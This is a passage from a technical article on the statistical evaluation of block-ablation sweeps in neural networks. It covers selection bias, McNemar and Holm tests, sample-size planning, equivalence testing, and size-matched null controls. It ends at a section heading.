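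Let $q$ be the share of examples that switch between right and wrong when the experimenter skips a block. A fixed example counts as +1, a broken one as −1 and any other as 0. If the true accuracy change is $\Delta$, these values have variance $q - \Delta^2$. For a harmless block, meaning one with $\Delta = 0$, the accuracy change over $N$ examples therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}$$

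With 500 examples and $q = 0.10$, this standard deviation is 1.4 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. So in a sweep of 32 harmless blocks, the largest gain from skipping a block should be about 2.9 points, or 14 to 15 questions.

A $q$ of 0.10 is realistic for a modest change to a language model. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task, and found a median $q$ of 0.12. The middle half of the values ranged from 0.064 to 0.225.

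The figure of 2.9 points assumes that the blocks' errors are independent. They aren't, because each network with a block skipped is tested on the same examples and compared with the same full network. If the full network gets an example wrong by a small margin, skipping almost any block might fix it. Part of the error therefore shifts every block's result in the same direction. Only the rest of the error can raise one block's result above the others, so only that part should be multiplied by 2.07.

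Hu and Tang (2026) measured this split in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores higher. The separate part was 44–60% of the variance. With the same split, the best of 32 harmless blocks would show a gain of 1.9 to 2.3 points, and the common part would shift the whole sweep by about a point in either direction. If nearly every block in a sweep seems slightly harmful, the full network may have scored low by chance on those examples. The experimenter can estimate the separate variance for a particular sweep by taking the per-example difference in correctness between two networks that each skip a different block, halving the variance of that difference, and averaging over pairs of blocks.

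Real differences between blocks reduce the bias without removing it. Suppose the true effects are spread normally around −1 point with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the separate noise is 1.4 points. The measured changes then have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and the best block should show about +2.6. The real share of its lead over the average block is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} = \frac{1^2}{1^2+1.41^2} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

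where $s$ is the spread of the true effects and $e$ is the separate noise. Its true effect is therefore only about +0.2 points. This correction is too weak if a few blocks do enormous damage, as the first block of a transformer often does, because they inflate $s$. Hu and Tang saw the same problem with occasional disastrous rewrites.

### McNemar's test

The paired analysis uses the per-example records from the sweep. Here is a block that raises accuracy from 80.0% to 83.2%:

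| | Right with block skipped | Wrong with block skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network right | 383 | 17 (broken) | 400 |
| Full network wrong | 33 (fixed) | 67 | 100 |
| Total | 416 | 84 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 examples that changed. If the block is harmless, each of these is equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, uses the exact form of the test. With $b$ fixed and $c$ broken examples, $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b + c$ trials and probability 0.5, and the two-sided p-value is

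$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right)$$

If skipping a block fixes 33 answers and breaks 17, $p = 0.033$. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of 500 questions would give about 0.19, because differences in question difficulty would count as noise.

The same accuracy change can be strong or weak evidence. A gain of 0.2 points on 10,000 images gives $p = 0.000002$ if skipping the block fixes 20 images and breaks none, but $p = 0.55$ if it fixes 520 and breaks 500.

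Some programs replace the exact binomial test with a chi-squared approximation, which can change a borderline result. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models 0.46 points apart on about 10,000 questions, for which the approximation gave $p = 0.049$ and the exact test gave 0.054. The exact test is slightly conservative, with a median power of 76% in Kotawala's simulations, compared with 79% for the approximation. Either is acceptable if the experimenter chooses before seeing the result.

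### Correcting for 32 blocks

A p-value of 0.033 is poor evidence that a block is harmful if the block was picked because skipping it gave the largest gain of the 32, though it would be fairly good evidence if the experimenter had named the block in advance. If all 32 blocks were harmless and their errors independent, there would be about a 56% chance that skipping at least one of them showed a gain with $p$ below 0.05.

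Holm's procedure corrects for this. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. If it is, the next one has to be below 0.05/31, then 0.05/30, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and that block and all the remaining ones count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the blocks' errors are correlated. The p-value of the block in the table is well above its threshold.

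If skipping a block breaks no examples, it must fix at least 11 to pass the first step. Fixing ten gives $p = 0.00195$, which is too high to pass, so a sweep of 32 blocks on ten examples can't produce a significant gain.

The bootstrap adds confidence intervals and also works for scores other than right or wrong. The program draws $N$ examples with replacement from the original $N$, recomputes every block's accuracy change, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a block's results form its interval. Each draw must keep an example's results for all blocks together to preserve the correlation between blocks.

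The same draws show how large the best gain could be by chance. In each draw, the program subtracts every block's original accuracy change from its new one and records the largest difference. A real gain should exceed the 95th percentile of these differences. Unlike Holm's procedure, this threshold accounts for the correlation between the blocks' accuracy changes, so it is often less strict.

Bootstrapping the score of the skip with the highest accuracy does not remove its selection bias, because every resample is drawn from the same examples on which that skip scored well by chance. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a corrected confidence interval for the top score that allows any dependence between the candidates' scores.

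All these methods assume independent examples. If a data set contains four paraphrases of each question, the paraphrases tend to change together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. For planning, the experimenter can divide the number of examples by

$$1 + (m-1)r$$

where $m$ is the group size and $r$ is the correlation of the per-example differences within a group. With $m = 4$ and $r = 0.5$, 500 examples are worth only 200. The adjustment can be enormous. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, Kotawala's estimate of the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 after grouping the questions by subject.

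### How many examples a sweep needs

To detect a real gain of $\delta$ with a given power (the probability that the test finds it), a paired test needs about

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,(q-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

examples, where the $z$ values are percentiles of the normal distribution. For one block named in advance, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power give 1.96 + 0.84. Correcting for 32 blocks lowers $\alpha$ to 0.0016 and raises the first value to 3.16. For a gain of 1 point at $q = 0.10$, the sweep needs

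$$N \approx \frac{(3.16+0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} = 16{,}000$$

Without the correction, the test would need about 7,850 examples. Halving the gain quadruples the number needed, and halving $q$ halves it. A sweep on 500 examples has 80% power only for gains of about 5.7 points or more.

An unpaired comparison would need more than three times as many examples, because at 80% accuracy two independent sets of answers have a combined variance of $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. Many sample-size calculators assume unpaired data. Kotawala also found that multiplying the results of three common calculators by $1-\rho$ to allow for pairing, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores, gives only half the required number of examples.

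### Probe set and test set

The alternative is to split the examples into a probe set and a test set. The experimenter skips each block in turn on the probe set, picks one, and measures how skipping it changes accuracy on the test set. The test examples weren't used to choose the block, so the measured change is unbiased. Only one block is tested on them, so the result needs no correction for 32 comparisons.

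Reporting the probe score instead can be badly misleading. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) split the tasks of 14 benchmarks into random halves, 200 times each. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, the best model on one half scored on average 1.96 points lower on the other half. Subtracting an estimate of this selection bias reduced the gap to 0.18 points. Hu and Tang's loops reused one small set for up to 20 rounds of selection, so their bias was larger. Their final score on a set of 16 questions exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points, and the gap was 1 to 5 points with a set of 256.

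Splitting the data prevents false claims about the chosen block, but the probe set must still be large enough to choose well. Suppose skipping one block really raises accuracy by 1 point and the other 31 blocks are harmless, with $q = 0.10$ and independent errors. The harmful block ranks first in the sweep 11% of the time with 500 probe examples, 28% with 2,000 and 76% with 8,000. With 20 examples and 32 harmless blocks, the largest measured gain is at least 15 points about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues choose a layer using 10 to 20 probe examples and test it on separate ones, which avoids the bias, but the choice still depends largely on chance.

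Testing several candidate blocks on the test set therefore makes sense. With four candidates, Holm's procedure starts at a threshold of 0.05/4, which is much less strict than 0.05/32.

Splitting also leaves fewer examples for choosing. When Hu and Tang selected a rewrite on half of their examples and required it to win on the other half too, the loops ended 1.6 points below those that kept the best scorer on the full set, though the difference was not significant. Confirmation may not be worth the examples it uses for someone who only wants a better model, but it is necessary for claiming that a block is harmful.

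The test set can be used only once. If the chosen block fails and the experimenter tries the next one on the same test examples, those examples become part of the search. A small test set can also be too noisy to be useful, even if it is unbiased. In Hu and Tang's study, 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

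With few labelled examples, the experimenter can repeat the split many times and average the test results, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does for searches over prompts and programs. The chosen block may differ between splits, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure of sweeping and skipping works. It can't show that any particular block is harmful.

### Searches with several steps

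The number of comparisons is often larger than the number of blocks, because separate halves, extra gate values and extra tasks all count. Running the 32-block sweep on ten tasks gives 320 comparisons. At 500 examples and $q = 0.10$, the best of 320 independent harmless comparisons would show a gain of about 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the best of 32. A correction has to count every variant the experimenter looked at, including discarded prompts and metrics.

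Searching for pairs of blocks to skip also adds comparisons, since testing every pair of 32 blocks takes 496 runs. Liu and colleagues also tried a shorter search, which finds the best single block to skip and then tests skipping it with each of the others, for 63 runs. If both steps use the same examples, skipping a second block has to improve on a score that is already partly luck. Finding no useful second block is then weak evidence that none exists.

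Adding examples until the p-value drops below 0.05 also raises the false positive rate, because each check is another opportunity for the p-value to cross the threshold by chance. Some tests allow continuous checking, but the one Kotawala used needed about 2.15 times as many examples as a test with a fixed sample size.

### Examples, prompts and training runs

McNemar's test and the bootstrap show whether a result would probably hold on other examples of the same kind, but not whether it would hold with a different prompt or in a retrained network.

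Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from drawing a particular set of questions from the noise in a model's answers to them. When a model samples its answers, it may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. If the experimenter collects $K$ answers per question from both networks and averages them, the standard error of the accuracy change is

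$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{questions}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)}$$

Suppose the variance is 0.02 from questions and 0.08 from answers. With 500 questions, sampling eight answers per question instead of one lowers the standard error from 1.4 points to 0.8. Wang found that answers usually contributed more noise than questions when comparing language models at ordinary sampling temperatures. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needed a difference of about 11 points to reach $p < 0.05$. Pairing and averaging reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaged scores are no longer simply right or wrong, so the bootstrap should replace McNemar's test.

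To estimate how many answers change by chance, one can run the full network twice with different decoding seeds and count the "fixed" and "broken" examples between the runs. If the two runs disagree on 8% of questions, and the network with a block skipped disagrees with the full one on 10%, most of those changes probably have nothing to do with the block. Giving both networks the same seed doesn't remove the chance differences, because their probabilities differ and the same random numbers can lead to different tokens.

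The experimenter should repeat the final test with several prompt templates. A decoding seed affects each question more or less independently, so its effect averages out over many questions, but a template affects all of them at once. Even ten thousand questions with one template provide only one observation of how the result depends on the template.

The training seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, so a test over examples can correctly find a significant difference between two networks trained by the same recipe with different seeds. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), networks trained from two seeds differed significantly in loss for one language-model design but not for another.

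Finding a harmful block in one checkpoint (one saved set of trained weights) is therefore evidence only about that checkpoint, which is enough for someone who wants to improve that model. Claiming that the architecture tends to produce a harmful block at a certain depth requires several training runs, each of which counts as a single observation. If the same block were harmful in all of five runs, a two-sided sign test would give $p = 0.0625$. If it were also harmful in a sixth, $p$ would fall to 0.031. Few researchers can afford this many runs for large models. Kousar and Zia had only one released checkpoint for each size of MambaVision, so they couldn't measure how much their block scores vary between training runs.

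### No significant change is not equivalence

If skipping a block causes no significant change in accuracy, the block may be redundant, or the test may have had too few examples to detect a change. To call the block redundant, the experimenter needs evidence that any change is no larger than a margin $m$, the largest change that would not matter, fixed before the test.

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the accuracy change is above $-m$, and the other tests whether it is below $+m$. If both pass at the 5% level, the block counts as equivalent to no block within the margin $m$. In practice, one checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the accuracy change lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

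Suppose skipping a block fixes 25 of 500 examples and breaks 25. The measured accuracy change is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points, so this can't establish equivalence even within 2 points. If the true change is zero and $q = 0.10$, establishing equivalence within 1 point with 80% power takes about 8,600 examples. Singh's formula gives about 6,200, but that many examples give only 60% power because both one-sided tests have to pass.

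A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared language models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant differences between the languages, but these were at most 4.8 points, within the margin.

The choice of equivalence margin can decide the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Kousar and Zia set their margin at 0.10 points after a pilot and before their main runs. They used it to compare skipped blocks with size-matched nulls, which add an unrelated disturbance of the same size. With a margin this narrow, a test of a single block has 80% power, even with 50,000 images, only if no more than about 0.6% of the images change between right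 and wrong.

Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated an equivalence margin in advance. Equal accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Of 145 compressed models in Singh's collection with exactly the same accuracy as the original on a task, 128 got a different set of questions right. Skipping a block may therefore change which questions a model gets right even if its accuracy stays the same.

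### A decision rule

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) sorts its results into "equivalent", "meaningfully worse" and "inconclusive", using a 90% interval and a margin fixed in advance. A similar rule works for blocks. Before the sweep, the experimenter fixes the checkpoint, task, prompts, metric, margin and number of candidates. After choosing the candidates on the probe set, the experimenter applies these rules to the test results:

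- A block is harmful if its accuracy change is positive and significant by McNemar's test, after Holm's correction for the number of candidates.
- It is redundant if it isn't harmful and the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin.
- The network needs the block if the whole interval lies below $-m$.
- Otherwise the block is undecided.

Here are some possible results for a single candidate with a margin of 1 point and $q = 0.10$:

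| Test examples | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy change (points) | 90% interval | McNemar $p$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 560 | 440 | +1.2 | +0.7 to +1.7 | 0.0002 | Harmful |
| 50,000 | 2,600 | 2,400 | +0.4 | +0.2 to +0.6 | 0.005 | Harmful, but by less than the margin |
| 10,000 | 505 | 495 | +0.1 | −0.4 to +0.6 | 0.78 | Redundant |
| 500 | 30 | 20 | +2.0 | −0.3 to +4.3 | 0.20 | Undecided |
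| 10,000 | 400 | 600 | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 | below 0.0001 | Needed |

The undecided block has the largest gain in the table. Anyone who wants to call many blocks redundant at once should apply Holm's procedure to the equivalence tests too, because each test has up to a 5% chance of labeling a block redundant when it matters. With 500 test examples and $q = 0.10$, no block can qualify as redundant within 1 point, so most will remain undecided.

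## Separating what the block computed from the disturbance of removing it

A significant accuracy change on fresh examples shows that skipping a block matters, but the change combines two effects. Skipping removes whatever the block computed, and it also gives the later blocks a stream unlike any they received in training. The later blocks may work poorly on that stream even if the skipped block contributed nothing useful.

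Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion, where the later blocks lose information about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement for the block's output carries false information. Spoofing makes the later blocks process the input as if it were a different one, or compute something they never computed in training. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on one component to tell them apart. If ablation only deletes the component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead outputs its value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

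Li and Janson argue that it makes little sense to require a replacement that keeps the network's internal values within the range seen in training, because the values of the network's components nearly determine one another. Changing one and leaving the rest alone almost always gives a combination that no real input would produce. Replacements differ in how badly they disrupt the later blocks.

A removal can also lower accuracy while the information stays in the stream. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to track the nesting depth of brackets, used a linear probe (a simple classifier) to find a direction in the stream that encoded the depth, and removed that direction. Task accuracy fell by close to a third, yet a new probe trained on the altered stream decoded the depth as well as before. Skipping a block could have the same effect if an earlier block had already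 written the same information in another form.

### Four replacement values

Let $f(x)$ be the block's output on example $x$, and let $\mu$ be its average over many examples. Then $f(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\delta(x)$ is the deviation for that example. The disturbance is the replacement value minus $f(x)$. With $V$ for the average of $\|\delta(x)\|^2$, the usual replacements compare as follows:

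| Replacement | Value used instead of $f(x)$ | What it removes | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The average and the deviation | $\|\mu\|^2 + V$ |
| Mean | $\mu$ | The deviation | $V$ |
| Resampling | $f(x')$, for another example $x'$ | The deviation, putting another example's in its place | $2V$ |
| Optimal constant | $a^*$, the constant with the lowest loss | The deviation, while also shifting the average | $\|a^*-\mu\|^2 + V$ |

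Skipping a block ordinarily means replacing its output with zero. If a block adds the same vector to the stream for every input, that vector carries no information about the input. Skipping the block could still reduce accuracy a lot, because the later blocks learned their weights with that vector present. Replacing the block's output with its mean would change nothing, since the mean is the same vector.

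Replacing the block's output with its mean gives the smallest average squared disturbance of any constant, but the mean can be a value the block never produces. For example, if a block outputs +5 for half the images and −5 for the rest, its mean is 0.

The experimenter also has to decide what to average over, and the choice can affect the result. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 prompts. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so a mean there could reveal which prompt the model was reading. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. In Kousar and Zia's experiment with fixed Mamba settings, accuracy fell by 1.14 points with one average for all positions and by 0.79 points with a separate average for each position.

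**Resampling** uses the block's real output from a different example, so it can pass wrong information to the later blocks, as in Li and Janson's classifier example. The result also depends on which examples the program draws.

**The optimal constant** is Li and Janson's proposal. Let $M(x)$ be the full network's output and $M(x;a)$ its output when the constant $a$ replaces $f(x)$. Then

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)$$

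They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement chosen independently of $x$, even a random one, can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants. Replacing the component with zero, its mean, a resampled value or $a^*$ removes the same information about the input, so any extra loss from the first three is spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even with $a^*$, because every possible value of a component may convey some information to the later blocks.

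In this form, the method can't find a harmful block, because nothing matches the full network's output better than the full network. Finding harm requires the true labels, as it does with partial gates. But a constant trained on true labels may raise accuracy by itself, for instance by pushing the network towards a class it predicts too rarely. A fair comparison would also train a constant to add to the block's normal output, then check whether removing the block raises accuracy further. Both constants need training examples separate from the test set.

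### How far zero and mean replacement agree

Li and Janson compared the replacements on each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP halves in GPT-2-small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences in which two people are named and one gives something to the other. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's predictions from the original ones. For the median component, the optimal constant had 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of the mean. It had only 11.1% of the effect of zero, so most of the effect measured by zeroing was spoofing.

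The replacement also changed which components looked important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which leaves most of the input's information in place. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant. These figures may overstate the problem for a sweep, because predictions can shift a lot without changing the top answer.

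Broad conclusions tend to hold whether a component's output is replaced with zero or with its mean. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the 1% of units in seven language models that responded most to a given grammatical rule. Accuracy on that rule fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed randomly chosen units. Mean replacement also reduced accuracy more for the selected units than for random ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed sets of heads, MLP halves and neurons from five language models and report that their conclusions hold for both replacements.

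Both studies used random controls with the same number of parts as the selected sets, and Li and Subramani also matched the types of part. Neither control matched the size of the disturbance. Removing the selected parts could do more damage because they write larger vectors to the residual stream, and agreement between zero and mean replacement wouldn't reveal that.

Finer distinctions, such as which of two groups of attention heads matters more, are less reliable. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had acquired through training on reasoning. On competition mathematics problems, zeroing these heads lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 59.0%, while zeroing heads associated with the original model lowered it to 53.0%. In a pilot with five heads of each kind, mean replacement lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50% for both kinds.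 The researchers chose zeroing for their main experiments partly because their prompts varied too much to construct a suitable mean. They describe zeroing as a test of complete removal rather than a faithful measure of what the heads do.

All these results concern parts smaller than a whole layer. Still, a claim that one block is harmful usually depends on a small difference, so any candidate is worth retesting with its output replaced by the mean instead of zero. If accuracy rises with both replacements, the gain doesn't depend on removing the block's average output. If it rises only with zero, the average output probably hurts accuracy, and subtracting that average might help more than skipping the whole block.

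### Adding a disturbance of the same size

Choosing a different replacement for the block's output changes both the size and the direction of the disturbance. Kousar and Zia instead leave the output in place and add an unrelated disturbance exactly as large as the one removal causes. If this lowers accuracy as much as removal does, the drop from removal doesn't show that the network needed what the block computed.

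The experiment covered three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B), which have 12, 12 and 15 blocks. In each block, the output of the attention or Mamba half was replaced with its mean over 256 images, while the MLP half was left running. The results below therefore show the effect of replacing the output of half a block with its mean, not of skipping the whole block. The 256 images were also in the test data, but leaving them out of the scoring changed no effect by more than 0.024 points.

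For a block with output $f$, the removal adds the disturbance $d = \mu - f$ to the stream. The two size-matched nulls modify $d$ before adding it:

- **Shuffled null:** The program reorders the channels of $d$ (the individual numbers in the vector) and adds the result to $f$. The order is random but stays the same for every image and token.
- **Sign-flip null:** The program keeps each number in its own channel but reverses the sign of about half of them.

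Suppose $f = (1, 5, 4, 2)$ and the mean is 4 in every channel. Replacing $f$ with the mean adds $d = (3, -1, 0, 2)$ to it and gives $(4, 4, 4, 4)$. Adding a shuffled $d$, such as $(0, 3, 2, -1)$, gives $(1, 8, 6, 1)$ instead. Flipping the signs of the second and fourth channels of $d$ before adding it gives $(4, 6, 4, 0)$. All three disturbances have the same length, $\sqrt{14}$.

Sign flipping leaves about half the channels in the same state as removal does, so it's a weaker control than shuffling. But unlike shuffling, it can't move a very large value into a channel whose values are normally small.

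The content effect is

$$C = \text{accuracy under the null} - \text{accuracy under the removal}$$

A positive $C$ means that removing the block hurts accuracy more than an unrelated disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia averaged the shuffled null over ten random orders. Each order applies to every image, so a large test set doesn't average out an unlucky order. The first block of one network had a content effect of +1.65 points with a single order and +0.32 with ten.

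### What Kousar and Zia found

In MambaVision-T, every removal lowered accuracy, by between 0.08 and 1.13 points, and the nulls lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The sign-flip null gave nearly the same average, −0.005 points. Only the last block had a significant content effect against the shuffled null. Removing that block lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, while the null lowered it by 0.04.

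A null that always matched the removal would be useless, so Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two networks without Mamba layers. DeiT-Small is a plain vision transformer with 12 layers. Swin-T also has 12 blocks, but it lowers the image resolution in stages, as MambaVision does. Here are the results for all five networks, using 50,000 ImageNet images and the shuffled null:

| Network | Average loss from removal (points) | Removal worse than null by up to | Null worse than removal by up to | Blocks with a significant content effect |
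|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1 of 12 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1 of 15 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 7 of 12 |

The test can clearly detect content effects. In DeiT-Small's second layer, removal lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the null. But the average over blocks is a poor summary of these effects. In the table, Swin-T's average content effect was only +0.07 points because large positive and negative effects in different blocks partly cancelled out. For the same reason, MambaVision-T's narrow interval would be weak evidence without the results for individual blocks.

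The nulls change the interpretation of the sweep for the first attention block in the third stage of MambaVision-T. Removing this block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block (McNemar p-value below $10^{-38}$), so a sweep would rank it as the most important. However, the shuffled null lowered accuracy by 1.29 points and the sign-flip null by 1.35. Removing the block also caused the largest disturbance, about 30% of the length of the stream.

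Some places in the network are more sensitive than others, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the damage. Removing one attention block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while removing one Mamba block lowered it by 0.08, though both disturbances were about 19% of the stream's length. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether the difference comes from the type of block or its position, because all the Mamba blocks in a stage come before the attention blocks.

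Resampling ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean replacement did (a rank correlation of 0.96). It did significantly more damage than mean replacement in seven blocks and significantly less in none. Kousar and Zia expected the greater damage because a resampled output disturbs the stream about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the mean does. But resampling also inserts content from another image, so either effect could explain the extra damage.

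The close match on ordinary photographs doesn't hold for every kind of image. Kousar and Zia repeated the test on 10,000 images with four types of corruption. No blocks had a significant content effect with reduced contrast, but four did with JPEG compression, four with noise and five with blur. With noisy images, removing the first Mamba block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its null did. They reused the means from clean images, which may have affected these results. In a separate test at a higher resolution, the average content effect was +0.23 points with recomputed means, but reusing the old means hid it.

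### Why small losses make the comparison lenient

Kousar and Zia's equivalence margin of 0.10 points is strict for DeiT-Small, where removing a block lowers accuracy by 2.10 points on average, but not for MambaVision-B, where the average drop is 0.11 points. Even if every null in MambaVision-B had left accuracy unchanged, the average content effect would have been 0.11 points, barely outside the margin.

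They therefore also report the content share, which compares the content effects with the damage. For blocks $b$ with content effect $C_b$, sampling variance $v_b$ and accuracy loss $\ell_b$ from removal,

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_b \max(C_b^2 - v_b,\, 0)}{\sum_b \ell_b^2}}$$

Subtracting $v_b$ corrects for noise, which would otherwise make every squared effect too large. $R = 0$ means that the nulls reproduce the damage from skipping each block, and $R = 1$ means that the content effects are as large as that damage.

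By this measure, MambaVision no longer looks unusual. Its content share is 0.20 for T, 0.42 for S and 0.25 for B, compared with 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, though the estimate for B is too noisy to distinguish from zero. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision does have content effects and differs from Swin-T mainly in that each removal does less damage.

DeiT-Small's high content share depends heavily on its first layer, where removal lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled null lowered it by 10.1. Without that layer, the paper's results give a share of about 0.46. In Swin-T, the first block accounts for most of the squared damage, and leaving it out instead raises the share, from 0.24 to about 0.43. So the large gap between the two controls comes mostly from one block in each.

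DeiT-Small's first layer also shows the main weakness of the method. The null can hurt far more than the removal, so it isn't a neutral measure of what any disturbance would do. A content effect near zero could therefore mean either that the block's content hardly matters, or that the network lost something useful and the null happened to push the stream in a direction that did equal damage. For MambaVision, Kousar and Zia's sign-flip results make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since the two nulls agreed closely.

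The result also depends on the metric. In MambaVision-T, the content effects on the correct class's rank were tiny throughout the network, but in Swin-T they were significant in 11 of 12 blocks, so the removed content affected the order of the classes as well as the network's confidence.

Kousar and Zia end with an eight-step checklist. For a single block, the experimenter records where the means came from, compares the removal with the full network on the same examples, and runs several draws of two kinds of null. The experimenter then checks whether damage follows the size of the disturbance, compares the content effects with both a fixed margin and the damage, and reports accuracy, log-probability and rank together. The remaining steps cover groups of blocks, where content mattered much more, and mechanisms inside a block.

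### Using the null to test a gain

All 63 removals in the five networks lowered accuracy, so Kousar and Zia had no gain to explain. The same comparison could also be used for harmful blocks, although they didn't test it that way. If skipping a block raises accuracy, the experimenter can check whether an unrelated disturbance of the same size raises it too.

A skip has the disturbance $d = -f$, so the shuffled null passes on

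$$h + f - \Pi f$$

where $h$ is the stream before the block and $\Pi$ reorders the channels. The experimenter runs the full network, the skip and at least ten shuffles on the same test examples, averages the shuffles for each example, and bootstraps the difference from the skip. Only the few blocks chosen on the probe set need this test. Adding the mean replacement helps to locate the problem. Here are some possible results, as accuracy changes in points from the full network:

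| Skip | Mean replacement | Shuffled null | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.9 | −0.5 | The part of the output that varies with the input hurts |
| +2.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | The block's average output hurts |
| +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.9 | Almost any disturbance of this size helps |
| +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | Part of the gain is specific to the block's output |

The block in the third row still counts as harmful for that model and task, because skipping it improves accuracy. But the result wouldn't support a claim that the block computes something misleading. A general disturbance might help by making the network choose an overused answer less often, or by changing the format of its output. It also helps to compare which examples the skip and the null fix. If they mostly fix the same ones, those examples were probably close to the decision boundary.

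Park and colleagues' results show why a control like this is useful. In their 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the heads associated with the original model raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 53.3%. They suggest that some heads may confuse the model. However, zeroing the reasoning heads also raised accuracy to 53.3%, and zeroing heads chosen for trivia questions raised it to 50.0%. The three sets weren't matched for how much their removal disturbed the model, and a 13-point gain is only about four problems. Still, the similar gains make it hard to attribute the improvement to what any one set of heads computes.

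A disturbance unrelated to what the block computed probably doesn't often improve accuracy. In Kousar and Zia's study, the average shuffled null also lowered accuracy for all 63 blocks, though those networks were doing the task they were trained for. Gains from general disturbances may be more common on a narrower or less familiar task.

The null can help explain a gain in accuracy only if skipping the block produces one. A null that lowers accuracy more than the skip does is not enough to show that the block is harmful. If the skip lowers accuracy by 0.5 points and the null lowers it by 1.5, one could argue that removing the block's content gained a point and the disturbance hid it. By the same argument, the content of DeiT-Small's first layer, where the null was worse than the skip by 8.7 points, would be lowering the network's accuracy by 8.7 points, which is implausible.

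The shuffled null also changes the stream's length differently from a skip. If $h$ and $f$ are roughly perpendicular, skipping the block makes the stream shorter, while the null usually makes it longer. With $f$ twice as long as $h$, the stream's length is about 2.2 times that of $h$ in the full network, 1 after the skip and 3 under the null. Later blocks normalize the stream before using it, so they receive quite different mixtures of old and new information. The mismatch is small when $f$ is short compared with $h$. Otherwise, the experimenter can rescale the null's stream to the length it has after a skip and check whether the result changes.

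The test needs many examples to detect small gains. With 50,000 images, the 95% intervals for the content effect of one MambaVision-T block were about ±0.1 points. With 1,000 similar images, they would be about ±0.7 points, so the test could distinguish a 2-point gain from a null near zero, but not a half-point gain.

### Networks trained with missing blocks

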